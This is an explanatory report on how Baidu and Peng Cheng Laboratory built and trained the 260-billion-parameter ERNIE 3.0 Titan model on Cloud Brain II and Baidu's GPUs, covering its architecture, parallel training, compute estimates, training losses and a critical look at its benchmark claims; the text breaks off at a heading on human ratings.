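# Baidu, Peng Cheng Laboratory and the training of ERNIE 3.0 Titan

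## The laboratory, the company and the cluster before the joint model

ERNIE 3.0 Titan is a Chinese language model with 260 billion parameters. It was developed jointly by Baidu, the Beijing company behind China's best-known search engine, and Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed research institute in Shenzhen. They announced it on 8 December 2021 under the name PCL-BAIDU Wenxin (鹏城-百度·文心). Baidu designed the model and provided PaddlePaddle, its software for training models. Part of the training ran on the laboratory's Cloud Brain II, a cluster of several thousand Huawei chips, and another part ran on Baidu's own cluster of Nvidia chips. Earlier in 2021 each partner had trained a large model without the other, and most of what they contributed to the joint model came from those two projects.

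### Language models and the race for size

A pretrained language model is a neural network that learns from a large amount of text before developers apply it to a specific task. During training, the network predicts a hidden word or the next one, and the training program adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make later predictions slightly better. Developers can then fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of one task, or give it the task directly, with a few worked examples in the input (few-shot) or none (zero-shot).

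Programmers describe such a network in a framework, a software library that works out the adjustments and sends the arithmetic to the hardware. The best-known frameworks in 2021 were Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch. The hardware is usually a set of accelerator chips, which carry out many multiplications at once. The two kinds relevant here are GPUs, which were originally graphics chips, and NPUs, which are designed for neural networks. The GPUs are Nvidia's V100s and the NPUs are Huawei's Ascend 910s. Somebody has to write code to make each framework run well on each kind of chip, so a chip maker with its own framework has an advantage on its own hardware.

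In 2020 the American company OpenAI presented GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. According to *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021), it made such an impression in China because it handled many tasks from a few examples or none, which spared users the work of labelling data and retraining, and because results on many tasks improved steadily as the model grew. But OpenAI offered only limited access over the internet, and 92.6 per cent of the words in GPT-3's training data were English, so a Chinese group that wanted an equivalent had to build one. The working assumption was that a larger model would perform better. VentureBeat's *Huawei trained the Chinese language equivalent of GPT-3* reported that the link between parameter count and sophistication had held up remarkably well.

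*ERNIE 3.0* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021) lists the Chinese models that followed: CPM with 2.6 billion parameters, CPM-2 with 11 billion, M6 with 100 billion and PanGu-α with 200 billion. Parameter counts for dense and sparse models aren't directly comparable, because a dense model uses all its parameters on every input and a sparse model uses only some of them. Google's Switch Transformer, a sparse model with about a trillion parameters, needed far less computing per word than a dense model of that size would. PanGu-α and ERNIE 3.0 Titan are both dense.

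### Peng Cheng Laboratory

The governments of Guangdong province and Shenzhen set up the laboratory in 2018, according to *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)*, a profile by MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China. The laboratory is formally a "new type of research and development institution" (新型研发机构), a Chinese policy category for research bodies outside the traditional state institutes. Cary (2022), in *Downrange*, a survey of Chinese cybersecurity training facilities, also names the province and the city as the funders but gives no sums. Cary dates the opening to 2019, which may be when work on site began rather than when the laboratory was founded.

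The central government's part is harder to establish, because much of the evidence is the laboratory's description of itself. Peng Cheng Laboratory writes in a recruitment text for doctoral students, *鹏城实验室与高校联合培养博士研究生国家专项计划*, that the central authorities approved its creation and that it is an important part of the country's "strategic science and technology force". Its earlier notice, *2021年南方科技大学-鹏城实验室联合培养博士研究生专项计划招生简章* (2021), is more concrete about its national role. Students in the joint programme take courses and receive their degrees at the Southern University of Science and Technology, and do their thesis research within major national research tasks that the laboratory has taken on. The science ministry also approved the laboratory as one of China's first open platforms for AI, as Shenzhen Daily's *Cloud Brain II to start computing test* (2020) reported on the city government's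 website.

The local governments' role is better documented. The Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Commission's *国际招标公告* (2019), an international call for architects, gives the laboratory's purpose as serving national and regional development strategies, with network communications, artificial intelligence and cyberspace security as its main fields. The city's Bureau of Public Works invited bids for a concept for a site of 1.36 million square metres and designs for a first phase with 408,000 square metres of floor space, and it set aside about 36.7 million yuan for the design work alone. The province and city thus created and paid for the laboratory, and the city managed the construction of its campus, while the central government gave it standing and research assignments.

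Gao Wen has directed the laboratory since its founding. He holds doctorates from the Harbin Institute of Technology (1988) and the University of Tokyo (1991) and belongs to the Chinese Academy of Engineering. He kept his chair at Peking University while running the laboratory in Shenzhen. A 2026 conference profile from Informa Tech lists him as a deputy to the National People's Congress, China's legislature, and as a former three-term member of the national political advisory conference.

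Baidu was joining a laboratory with many other partners. Cary counts 21 universities, 13 research organisations and 25 companies among them by 2022, including the National University of Defense Technology. Cary judges that the military may use the laboratory's cyber range, a simulated network for practising attack and defence, to rehearse offensive operations. Such concerns later led the US Commerce Department to restrict exports to the laboratory.

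### Cloud Brain II

Huawei and the laboratory developed the cluster together. In September 2020 it moved into an industrial park in Shenzhen's Nanshan district, where it took up 3,011 square metres. Shenzhen Daily reported that tests would start that October, and that the laboratory would link four of Huawei's Atlas 900 clusters to reach 1,000 petaFLOPS. One petaFLOPS is a quadrillion arithmetic operations per second.

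The fullest description of the finished machine comes from an undated slide deck by Gao, in *The Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System*, a talk for the United Nations' AI for Good programme. The deck includes results from June 2021, so he cannot have finished it before then. Gao gives 4,096 Ascend 910 chips, 2,048 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 64 petabytes of storage. Each Ascend chip has a peak of 256 teraFLOPS at half precision, meaning that it stores each number in 16 bits, which is accurate enough for most of the arithmetic in training. The total follows directly:

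4,096 × 256 teraFLOPS = 1,048,576 teraFLOPS ≈ 1.05 exaFLOPS

That meets the target of 1,000 petaFLOPS, but only as a theoretical peak, which no real training run sustains. It also isn't equivalent to the "exascale" milestone that Shenzhen Daily mentioned in the same article, because the usual supercomputer rankings use 64-bit numbers, which take much more work per operation. Cary's estimate that Cloud Brain II was half as fast as Fugaku, the Japanese machine then at the top of those rankings, can likewise be true only at reduced precision.

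Large models need fast connections as much as fast chips, since thousands of chips have to exchange results at every step. Gao reports that the engineers replaced the two x86 processors in each node with four of Huawei's Kunpeng processors, quadrupled the bandwidth of the data network from two 25-gigabit links to two 100-gigabit links, and added 48 switches so that all 512 nodes could communicate at full speed. The figures are consistent, since 4,096 chips and 2,048 CPUs across 512 nodes come to eight chips and four CPUs per node.

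Gao listed the machine's purposes under national strategy and local demand. The national purposes were its role as an open innovation platform for "new-generation" AI and its place among the major science facilities of the national planning commission's 14th Five-Year Plan. The local ones were the research standing of the Greater Bay Area, which joins Guangdong's main cities with Hong Kong and Macao, and Shenzhen's own need for large AI applications. He also said the laboratory wanted to supply computing power, data and models to the AI community at large. Lending the cluster to a company from Beijing fits this aim better than the local ones.

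Gao calls the cluster's training speed internationally advanced, citing results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark that times how long a system takes to train a standard model. His two main rankings compare only systems of equal size. In image classification with 1,024 chips, he ranks Cloud Brain II second, at 0.65 minutes against 0.58 for Nvidia's A100, a newer chip than the V100. In language processing with 256 chips, he ranks it first, at 2.69 minutes, but the Nvidia times he compares this with, 3.36 and 3.77 minutes, come from an earlier round of the benchmark, and vendors tend to improve their software between rounds. Much larger Google and Nvidia systems finished the same language task in about a third of a minute. The results do show that hundreds of Huawei's chips could work together efficiently, which would matter to a partner with a large model to train.

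### PanGu-α, the cluster's first large language model

In April 2021 a joint team from the laboratory, Huawei and Peking University presented PanGu-α, a model with 200 billion parameters that the team described as the largest Chinese language model to date. Press coverage tended to treat it as Huawei's model. Peng Cheng Laboratory's *PanGu-α Introduction*, which accompanies the code, states that the laboratory led the team and that all the training ran on Cloud Brain II.

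Zeng and colleagues filtered about 80 terabytes of raw text down to 1.1 terabytes, most of it web pages and e-books. The rest included Baidu's online encyclopedia and question-answering data. The main engineering problem was memory. The parameters alone took up around 750 gigabytes and a single chip held 30 to 40 gigabytes, so the model needed about twenty chips to store its parameters and several times that many to train. The team divided its 64 layers into 16 groups, spread each group over several chips, and ran copies of the whole arrangement in parallel on different batches of text.

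The team trained PanGu-α on 2,048 Ascend chips, half the cluster, for the first 130,000 steps and on 1,024 for the next 130,000, because it wanted the rest for other experiments. *鹏程·盘古*, a later article by members of the same group (Zeng, Su and colleagues, 2022), states that the method scales to 4,096 processors, but this run did not use that many. The error was still falling when training stopped, and Zeng and colleagues call their models under-trained. They measured few-shot performance only on two smaller versions, of 2.6 and 13 billion parameters, and for the full model they mostly show samples of its writing. PanGu-α therefore showed that Cloud Brain II could train a dense model of this size, but provided much less evidence of how good such a model would be.

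PanGu-α ran entirely on Huawei technology: the chips, their low-level software, the cloud platform that scheduled the jobs, and MindSpore, the framework in which the team wrote the model. The laboratory was also putting effort into MindSpore. Gao reports that its open-source community had held three rounds of events to convert existing models to the framework, producing more than 70 models.

This was awkward for Baidu, because PaddlePaddle competes with MindSpore for the same Chinese developers. This report infers Baidu's motives, but the incentive is clear enough. If the country's most prominent public AI cluster ran large models only in Huawei's framework, researchers who wanted to use the cluster would learn that framework and write their code in it. Training a record-size model there with PaddlePaddle would show that Baidu's software could run on Huawei's chips at scale and that Baidu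 did not depend on Nvidia hardware. The laboratory also stood to gain, because a machine meant for the whole AI community is more useful if it supports more than one vendor's software.

### PaddlePaddle and the first ERNIE 3.0

Baidu launched PaddlePaddle in 2016 and develops it as open source. In December 2021, four days after announcing the joint model, the company released version 2.2 at a conference in Shanghai. *Baidu Upgrades China's Biggest AI Platform PaddlePaddle for Nearly 4.1 Million Developers* (Zhang, 2021) reports Baidu's own figures: nearly 4.1 million developers, 476,000 models, 157,000 companies and institutions served, and the largest market share among China's deep learning platforms. It is unclear how active a person had to be to count as a developer, or whether the market comparison included TensorFlow and PyTorch, which many Chinese programmers used. Still, PaddlePaddle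 was a large commercial project by then, and Baidu had reason to protect it.

Baidu had no very large model in early 2021. ERNIE 3.0, which it introduced in July, had 10 billion parameters, a twentieth as many as PanGu-α. Sun and colleagues, all at Baidu, argued that size was not all that mattered. They wrote that models like GPT-3 learned from plain text alone, with no explicit store of facts, and were trained only to predict the next word, which left them comparatively weak when fine-tuned for tasks that require understanding a passage.

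ERNIE 3.0 addresses the second complaint through its architecture. A large shared network of 48 layers learns general features of language, and two small networks of 12 layers each build on its output. One reads text in both directions and is used for understanding, while the other reads only forwards and is used for writing. A developer can fine-tune one of the small networks without retraining the large shared one.

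To address the first complaint, the team used a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as triples of an entity, a relation and another entity. Baidu's graph held more than 50 million facts. The team paired a triple with an encyclopedia sentence that mentioned both entities, then hid either the relation or some words of the sentence. The model had to read the sentence to recover the relation, and could draw on the triple to recover the words. The graph was a small part of the training data, with 0.7 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) repeated ten times, compared with 314.7 billion from web pages. The whole corpus took up 4 terabytes, nearly four times as much as PanGu-α's, and Sun and colleagues believed it was the largest yet assembled for Chinese. Much of it came from Baidu's own search and question-and-answer services, a source few competitors could match.

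The paper reports better results than earlier models on 54 Chinese language tasks. An English version took first place on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, on 3 July 2021, with 90.6 per cent against 89.8 for humans. These results are good evidence for the system as a whole but weaker evidence for the knowledge graph, since ERNIE 3.0 also differed from most of its rivals in size, data and architecture.

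Baidu trained ERNIE 3.0 in PaddlePaddle on 384 V100 GPUs. According to Gao, the Ascend 910 is twice as fast as a V100, which would give Cloud Brain II about 21 times the peak computing power of the GPUs used to train ERNIE 3.0. ERNIE 3.0 Titan kept ERNIE 3.0's two-part design and had 26 times as many parameters.

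## How the model was trained on two different clusters in 2021

The December announcement obscured where the training took place, but about two weeks later, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021) wrote in *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* that they trained the model on "both NPU clusters at PengCheng Lab and GPU clusters in Baidu". *End-to-End Adaptive Distributed Training on PaddlePaddle* (Ao, Wu and colleagues, 2021), a companion paper on the software, acknowledges support from Cloud Brain II, which identifies the laboratory's computing system.

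The model paper has 29 authors, 25 from Baidu and four from the laboratory: Yang Xiang, Wei Zeng, Ge Li and the director, Gao Wen. Xiang is one of three authors credited with equal contributions. Zeng had been first author of the PanGu-α paper, so the laboratory contributed at least some experience of training a very large model on the same machine. The software paper has ten authors from Baidu and three from Peking University, including Zeng.

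### A very wide network

Like ERNIE 3.0, ERNIE 3.0 Titan has a shared network with 48 layers and two small networks with 12 layers each. All three are Transformers, the standard architecture for language models. Each layer has an attention part, where tokens exchange information, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. A Transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, whose length is called the network's width. The shared network has a width of 12,288, and the small ones have a width of 768.

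These dimensions are enough to work out the model's size. The feed-forward part of each shared layer uses two large matrices to expand the 12,288 numbers to 196,608 and then reduce them to 12,288 again. The attention part uses four square matrices.

Feed-forward: 2 × 12,288 × 196,608 ≈ 4.83 billion weights per layer

Attention: 4 × 12,288² ≈ 0.60 billion weights per layer

Shared network: 48 × 5.44 billion ≈ 261 billion weights

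The feed-forward matrices therefore hold 89 per cent of the parameters. The two small networks add about 85 million each. The sum omits some smaller items, such as the table of word representations, but it agrees with the "over 260 billion" parameters that Sun and colleagues report.

Most Transformers of the time expanded the feed-forward part by a factor of four rather than 16, and with that factor the same network would have had about 87 billion parameters. The team widened the feed-forward part because its chips had only 32 gigabytes of memory. To predict a word, a language model compares its final list of numbers with a table that has an entry for every token in the vocabulary, and each entry is as long as the network is wide. A wider network therefore needs a larger table, and Sun and colleagues found that a machine with eight 32-gigabyte cards would have had difficulty loading it. Widening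 only the inside of the feed-forward part leaves the table unchanged.

The researchers don't explain why they enlarged the model's feed-forward matrices instead of adding layers. GPT-3 has the same width as ERNIE 3.0 Titan but 96 layers, and PanGu-α has 64. ERNIE 3.0 Titan's lead in parameter count therefore comes entirely from its feed-forward matrices, and the paper has no experiment comparing this approach with making the model deeper.

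### Splitting the model over hundreds of chips

Memory was the main difficulty in training, as it had been for PanGu-α. According to Sun and colleagues, GPT-3 needs 2.1 terabytes for its parameters and optimizer states, which is 12 bytes per parameter. The optimizer used here, Adam, decides how far to change each parameter and keeps two running averages for it, so 12 bytes would cover the parameter and both averages at 4 bytes each. At the same rate, ERNIE 3.0 Titan needs about 3.1 terabytes, or 98 chips with 32 gigabytes each, before the chips store any intermediate results. A single shared layer needs 65 gigabytes, slightly more than two chips can hold. PaddlePaddle's hybrid parallelism therefore combined four ways of splitting the work.

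Tensor parallelism divides the matrices within a layer. If eight chips share a feed-forward part, each handles 24,576 of the 196,608 inner values, and the chips then add up their partial results. They do this in every layer, so the method needs very fast connections and works best among chips in the same machine. Baidu's engineers also wrote divided versions of the word table and the output layer, which saved memory where it had limited the network's width.

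Pipeline parallelism assigns successive layers to successive groups of chips. The software splits each batch of text into smaller pieces and sends them through one after another, so that later groups can start before earlier ones have finished the whole batch. Some chips are still idle at the beginning and end of a batch, and the slowest group limits the speed of the others. These delays are harder to limit in ERNIE 3.0 Titan than in GPT-3, whose layers are all alike, because the small networks at the top take a different amount of time from the large layers below them.

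With data parallelism, several complete copies of the model process different parts of the batch. After each step, the copies average their gradients, the corrections each has calculated, so they remain identical. Each copy would normally store the same optimizer states. The fourth method, sharded data parallelism, removes this duplication by dividing the states among the chips. It builds on Microsoft's ZeRO technique, and Baidu's version lets engineers choose the number of shards separately from the number of copies.

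The best way to combine the four depends on the hardware. The framework that Ao and colleagues describe therefore separates how a model is split from which device gets each piece. It records the speed and memory of each device in the cluster and the bandwidth between them. A cost model then predicts the time and memory an arrangement will need, using measured times for calculations and formulas for communication. A planner can search for a good arrangement automatically, or engineers can set one by hand. Neither paper makes clear which method the ERNIE 3.0 Titan team used.

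The framework performed well on Nvidia's chips. Ao and colleagues used it to train a GPT-type model with 146 billion parameters on 512 V100s and reached 48.65 per cent of the chips' theoretical peak performance. They do not report this percentage for ERNIE 3.0 Titan on either kind of chip.

### Adapting the training to Huawei's chips

The Ascend chips were fast at large calculations with 16-bit numbers, but Sun and colleagues describe three problems with using them. The chips took longer than GPUs to start each operation, which matters little for a huge matrix but a lot for the small layers at the top of the model. They also performed badly when the dimensions of the data changed from one step to the next, as often happens in language models because passages differ in length. Finally, Baidu's engineers had to connect PaddlePaddle to Huawei's software while that software was still changing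 quickly.

For the last problem, the team used the Ascend Computing Language (ACL), an interface for calling the chip's operations directly, instead of Huawei's graph engine, which works with a description of the whole network. ACL suited PaddlePaddle better because PaddlePaddle can run a program one operation at a time. The team also converted changing shapes to fixed ones. For the small layers it changed how the pipeline divided the model, and the papers give results for this change:

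| How the model was divided | Ascend chips | Copies of the model | Batch size | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As on GPUs | 392 | 1 | 512 | baseline |
| Adapted to Ascend | 480 | 1 | 512 | 2.19 × baseline |
| As on GPUs | 1,568 | 4 | 2,048 | baseline |
| Adapted to Ascend | 1,920 | 4 | 2,048 | 2.17 × baseline |

In the larger test, the team used 22 per cent more chips and processed text 2.17 times as fast, so each chip processed text about 1.8 times as fast.

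If eight chips shared each pipeline stage, 392 chips would make 49 stages: one for each of the 48 shared layers and one for everything else. The adapted version would have 60 stages, 12 of them for the remaining parts. Neither paper confirms this layout, but it would explain why a few extra chips helped so much. A single overloaded stage at the end would have slowed the other 48, and spreading its work over more chips would have let the whole pipeline run faster.

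The comparison is useful for engineers moving a model from one kind of chip to another, because it shows that a layout designed for GPUs can waste nearly half of an Ascend cluster's potential. It doesn't compare the Ascend chips with the V100s. Ao and colleagues label the baseline "Same as GPUs", but both rows of each comparison report runs on Ascend chips, and neither paper gives the throughput in tokens per second.

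Both papers also report a weak scalability of 91.7 per cent. Weak scalability measures how much of the ideal speed remains when the number of chips and the amount of work grow together. Going from 480 chips to 1,920, with a batch four times as large, should ideally quadruple the throughput. At 91.7 per cent, throughput would be about 3.7 times as high, if the smaller test was the reference point. This is a good result for the cluster's network, but it is weak evidence of how well each chip was used. The ratios in the table imply that the slow GPU-style layout scaled just as well, at about 92 to 93 per cent, because adding complete copies of the model is the easiest way to scale up, since the copies mainly need to exchange gradients at each step.

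Ao and colleagues write of "thousands of AI processors", but the largest configuration they report has 1,920. That is less than half of the processors in Cloud Brain II and slightly fewer than the PanGu-α team had used. It is unclear whether the main training run used 1,920 processors or only the scaling test did.

With this many chips, hardware failures are routine. Sun and colleagues mention GPU memory errors and faults in machines' internal connections that suddenly slowed communication. PaddlePaddle can replace a faulty machine automatically and resume from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the state of its training. To limit the time lost, it saves checkpoints just before a job shuts down, frequently in the chips' own memory, and less often on permanent storage. Ao and colleagues report that, over a month of Baidu's ordinary operations, this reduced the number of failed long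 jobs that had to be rerun by 34.49 per cent. They give no separate figure for ERNIE 3.0 Titan.

### How the two clusters may have divided the work

It is unlikely that one job ran in Beijing and Shenzhen at the same time, though "trained on both clusters" could mean that. In May 2022 Baidu and the laboratory published a method for this kind of training, *Nebula-I* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). It connected a GPU cluster at Baidu with an NPU cluster at the laboratory over links that carried at most 170 and 60 megabits per second. The links between nodes inside Cloud Brain II were hundreds of times faster.

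At 170 megabits per second, the clusters would have needed almost seven hours at every training step to exchange gradients for 260 billion parameters, at two bytes each. Running the first layers in one city and the last in the other would have required sending less data, but the intermediate results for one batch of 2,048 passages, each 512 tokens long, would still have taken about 20 minutes to send in one direction. Compression could have reduced these times, though hardly by enough. The partners may have had a faster line in 2021, but neither of that year's papers mentions one.

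In the *Nebula-I* experiment, one cluster ran a small model that replaced some of the words in a text, and the other trained a larger model to detect the replacements. To save bandwidth, Xiang and colleagues even gave up the common technique of having the two models share their word tables, so that only the numbers identifying a few words had to cross the link. The larger model had 550 million parameters, about 1/470 as many as ERNIE 3.0 Titan. The team describes its work as the first, to its knowledge, to properly introduce collaborative training across cloud clusters. Nine of its members had co-written the ERNIE 3.0 Titan paper, and they probably would not have made this claim if they had already trained a far larger model that way.

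The clusters more likely worked separately. One could have begun the training and the other continued it from a checkpoint. A full checkpoint of 3.1 terabytes would take about 41 hours to send at 170 megabits per second, which is manageable if done only once or twice. Ao and colleagues discuss converting saved parameters when a job moves to a different layout, which such a transfer would require. Alternatively, Baidu may have developed and tested the model on its own GPUs and done most of the training in Shenzhen, or the other way round. The GPU failures and the Ascend scaling tests suggest that both clusters did substantial work, but they don't show how much each contributed.

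### How much computing the training took

The two 2021 papers do not give the number of tokens the model processed, how long the training took, each cluster's share of it or its cost. According to *Estimation*, a guide to the research group Epoch AI's database of AI models, papers often don't report these quantities straightforwardly, so the group has to estimate some of them.

*Compute-intensive models*, an online table that appears to come from the same group, gives an estimate of about 10²⁴ operations for training ERNIE 3.0 Titan. The estimate uses the standard rule that training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections.

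6 × 260 billion parameters × 668 billion tokens ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about 3.3 times the 3.14 × 10²³ operations that Sun and colleagues give for GPT-3. The token count is the weak part of this estimate. The table's compilers assumed that the 4-terabyte training corpus held 167 million tokens per gigabyte and that the model was trained on all of it once. The smaller ERNIE 3.0 used the same corpus but was trained on only 375 billion tokens. If ERNIE 3.0 Titan was trained on the same number, the total would be about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. The total could have been lower still in December 2021, because Sun and colleagues describe the model they tested as insufficiently trained and still in training.

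A second outside source, *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023), a survey for the Centre for the Governance of AI, is less reliable. Ding and Xiao list 4.2 × 10²² operations in their table, but the figure in their text works out at 3.1 × 10²³. The figure in the text is based on 2,048 V100s running for 28 days, which Sun and colleagues calculated for GPT-3, not for their own model. Ding and Xiao don't explain how they derived the figure in the table, which would correspond to only 27 billion tokens. By their account, the PanGu-α team stopped after 40 billion.

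The known hardware could have performed the computation in either of the larger estimates. If 1,920 Ascend chips ran at 30 per cent of their theoretical peak, an assumed but plausible rate, they would complete 5.9 × 10²³ operations in about 46 days and 1.04 × 10²⁴ in about 82. Even without Baidu's GPUs, there was enough time for either run between July 2021, when ERNIE 3.0 was introduced, and December, when Titan was announced.

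## The December 2021 announcement and what the tests showed

At the press conference on 8 December 2021, Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory made four main claims about ERNIE 3.0 Titan, according to Synced's *Peng Cheng Laboratory & Baidu Release PCL-BAIDU Wenxin* (2021), an article on an AI news site:

- It was the world's first "knowledge-enhanced" language model on the scale of 100 billion parameters.
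- It was the largest "monolithic" Chinese language model.
- It achieved the best results to date on more than 60 language tasks and advanced more than 30 few-shot and zero-shot benchmarks.
- Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, could remove up to 99.98 per cent of its parameters and keep comparable performance.

Sun and colleagues support the claim about size in their paper on the model, which they call the largest dense Chinese model as far as they know. "Monolithic" presumably meant "dense". The model's lead over other Chinese models was narrow, since Yuan 1.0 had 245 billion parameters. Microsoft and Nvidia had already announced an English model with 530 billion. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is about nine times as large as ERNIE 3.0 Titan, with 2.4 trillion parameters according to China Daily (2026).

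The claim to be first is harder to test, because "knowledge-enhanced" is Baidu's name for its method of training on facts from a knowledge graph as well as on text. Other developers had little reason to compete for the label. Sun and colleagues did not train a version of the model without the graph, so their results don't show how much the graph helped. Baidu's chief technology officer, Wang Haifeng, also said at the press conference that using knowledge gave the model "great interpretability", but the paper reports no experiment that tests this.

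The "more than 60 tasks" are 68 datasets covering 12 kinds of task. The team used 30 for fine-tuning, 9 for few-shot tests and 29 for zero-shot tests. Only 52 of these datasets are different, because the total counts some more than once. All nine few-shot datasets and seven of the fine-tuning datasets were also used in the zero-shot tests.

Baidu repeated the figure of over 60 tasks to its investors in March 2022. In its *Annual Report 2021* (2022), the company wrote more cautiously that the model "performs well" on 30 few-shot and zero-shot benchmarks. It presented the model there as its own release, without mentioning the laboratory.

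### Training for "credible" and "controllable" text

ERNIE 3.0 Titan kept most of the training tasks of the smaller ERNIE 3.0. Sun and colleagues added two because they thought users of models like GPT-3 had too little control over the output and could not rely on it to be factually accurate. The paper illustrates both new tasks with a news item that begins by reporting what Lampard, the football manager, said about Chelsea. Each task has a loss, a number that measures the model's errors and that training is meant to reduce.

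The self-supervised adversarial loss teaches the model to tell original text from text that ERNIE 3.0 wrote. The team took 2 million paragraphs from the training corpus as originals. To make the counterparts, it gave ERNIE 3.0 the first one to three sentences of a paragraph and had it write the rest, up to a limit of 512 tokens. ERNIE 3.0 Titan then had to classify each passage:

L_a = −Σₙ log P(yₙ | hₙ)

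Here hₙ is the list of numbers the network uses to summarise passage n, yₙ is the correct label ("original" or "generated"), and P is the probability the model assigns to that label. A passage adds about 0.11 to the loss if the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives 0.1. After training, the model can score several of its own drafts and discard those that look generated.

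Sun and colleagues call this score "credibility", but the label records where a text came from, not whether it is true. The newspaper's article counts as original even if it misquoted Lampard, and ERNIE 3.0's version counts as generated even if it happened to continue the story correctly. The corpus also contains novels, so fiction can appear among the positive examples.

Such a filter can still be useful. Sun and colleagues expect it to catch repeated words, clumsy sentences and contradictions, and a text without contradictions will sometimes be more accurate. But the classifier never compares a statement with a source, and the team did not test whether filtering made the output more accurate. The classifier was also trained on ERNIE 3.0's mistakes, but it is used to judge a larger model whose mistakes may be harder to spot.

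The idea came partly from Grover, an earlier system for detecting machine-written fake news. Grover's developers wanted to know whether a machine had written an article, so labelling text by its origin suited their purpose. Such a label is much less suited to Sun and colleagues' aim of producing text "factually consistent with the real world". Baidu later treated accuracy as a separate goal. Baidu (2025) lists factuality among the main improvements in its ERNIE X1.1 model, and Deep News' *Baidu Unveils Upgraded Wenxin Large Model X1.1* (2025) reports that Wang attributed a 34.8 per cent gain to training that checked answers for consistency with knowledge.

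Sun and colleagues also report that the adversarial loss made training faster. They trained one network with the loss and one without, and the first improved faster at predicting hidden words. Both were only as large as one of the small 12-layer networks at the top of ERNIE 3.0 Titan. The team did not repeat the comparison at a larger size, so it is unclear whether the full model benefited. The comparison also measures speed in training steps, which leaves out the computing needed to generate the passages.

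The controllable loss is ordinary next-word prediction on a text preceded by a description, which can give the text's genre, topic, keywords, sentiment and length. For the football item, the genre is news, the topic is sports, the keywords are Lampard, Chelsea and UCL (the Champions League), the sentiment is positive and the length is about 85 words. The model learns to predict each word of the article from the description and the words before it. A user can later supply a similar description and let the model write the article.

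The model sees such prompts only about half the time:

Without prompts: L_c = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

With prompts: L_c = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, prompts)

In both cases xₜ is the next token, and the sum runs over the tokens of the training passages. The team left the prompts out of half the passages so that the model would not depend on them. It also dropped each attribute with a probability of one half. If these choices were independent, the model saw all five attributes together in one passage out of 64.

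The texts were labelled automatically. The genre came from the source of each text, and the length from a token count. Baidu's existing software assigned each text keywords, a sentiment and one of 26 topics. The model represents genre with up to 64 learned vectors, while the other attributes are written out as text.

The evidence that this control works is mostly sample outputs. Sun and colleagues did measure length, and found that the model wrote more when they asked for more. They also noticed that requests for short text tended to produce bare statements of fact, such as that Beijing is the capital of China, and requests for long text produced passages resembling novels or web pages, so the attributes are not fully independent.

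### Benchmark results

The most useful comparison is with ERNIE 3.0, a much smaller model of the same design. All scores below are percentages. They measure accuracy, except on WebQA, where the score averages the exact-match rate with a measure that gives credit for partly correct answers.

| Dataset | Task | Setting | ERNIE 3.0 | ERNIE 3.0 Titan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLPCC2014-SC | Sentiment of shopping reviews | Fine-tuned | 86.00 | 86.32 |
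| C3 | Multiple-choice reading | Fine-tuned | 86.69 | 87.59 |
| DogWhistle Outsider | Coded language | Fine-tuned | 38.22 | 38.61 |
| CMRC2017 | Missing words | Zero-shot | 56.66 | 74.63 |
| WebQA | General questions | Zero-shot | 30.74 | 45.27 |
| CKBQA | Knowledge questions | Zero-shot | 20.64 | 24.12 |
| CMRC2019 | Missing sentences | Zero-shot | 75.00 | 75.00 |

After fine-tuning, the larger model was usually better by less than one percentage point. On some datasets ERNIE 3.0 had left little room for improvement, but this doesn't explain the result for DogWhistle, where both models were wrong more than 60 per cent of the time. The team reports no repeated runs for the larger model, so some of the smallest differences could be due to chance. For a company that can collect training examples for a task, these results give little reason to pay for a model 26 times as large.

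The zero-shot gains were larger but uneven, and not all of them came from the model. For example, on CHID, a test in which the model chooses Chinese idioms to fill blanks in a passage, the score rose from ERNIE 3.0's published 77.78 to 86.21. But the team had added the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for matching items one to one, to prevent the model from using the same idiom twice. Without it, ERNIE 3.0 Titan scored 77.32, slightly below ERNIE 3.0.

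The choice of method also affected results when the model classified text without being trained for the task. Researchers have to turn the model's word probabilities into an answer. They can calculate how likely the word "sports" is after a news article, or how likely the article is after the word "sports", and the two calculations can give different answers. Sun and colleagues tried eight such methods on five datasets. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, accuracy ranged from 32.50 to 53.75 per cent, and they reported the highest figure as the model's result. The second-best method scored 46.88 per cent, below the 48.13 per cent scored by a 13-billion-parameter version of Yuan 1.0.

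The team reported its zero-shot results on development sets, which researchers use to choose between methods. Picking the best method on the same data used to report results tends to make a model look better than it is. Rival teams may have done the same. The team reported few-shot results on separate test sets as well, and these show how much the choice of data can matter. On the few-shot version of the same sentence task, ERNIE 3.0 Titan beat ERNIE 3.0 by 6.87 points on the development set and by 1.08 on the test set. For its few-shot tests, the team adjusted the model's parameters on a small number of examples, whereas GPT-3's few-shot tests placed the examples in the input.

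The claim of "best results to date" also depends on which models ERNIE 3.0 Titan was compared with. The full Yuan 1.0, a model of similar size, has scores for only 5 of the 29 zero-shot datasets. ERNIE 3.0 Titan beat it on all five, by 0.64 to 4.80 points, though on the reading test CMRC2018 it led only in exactly correct answers, and Yuan 1.0 did better on partial matches. The largest margin was on WebQA, which consists of questions from Baidu's own question-and-answer site. Sun and colleagues do not report checking whether any of these questions were also in the training corpus.

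On most of the other zero-shot datasets, the models used for comparison had 13 billion parameters or fewer. The results are good evidence that ERNIE 3.0 Titan was among the strongest Chinese models of 2021, but weaker evidence that its size or its knowledge graph was the reason. On CKBQA, which tests recall of facts without a reference text, it answered fewer than a quarter of the questions correctly.

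Synced does not mention that Sun and colleagues ran all these tests on an "insufficiently pre-trained" model. They expected further training to improve it, which might have widened its small gains over ERNIE 3.0, but the paper gives no later scores.

### Human ratings and the comparison with GPT-3

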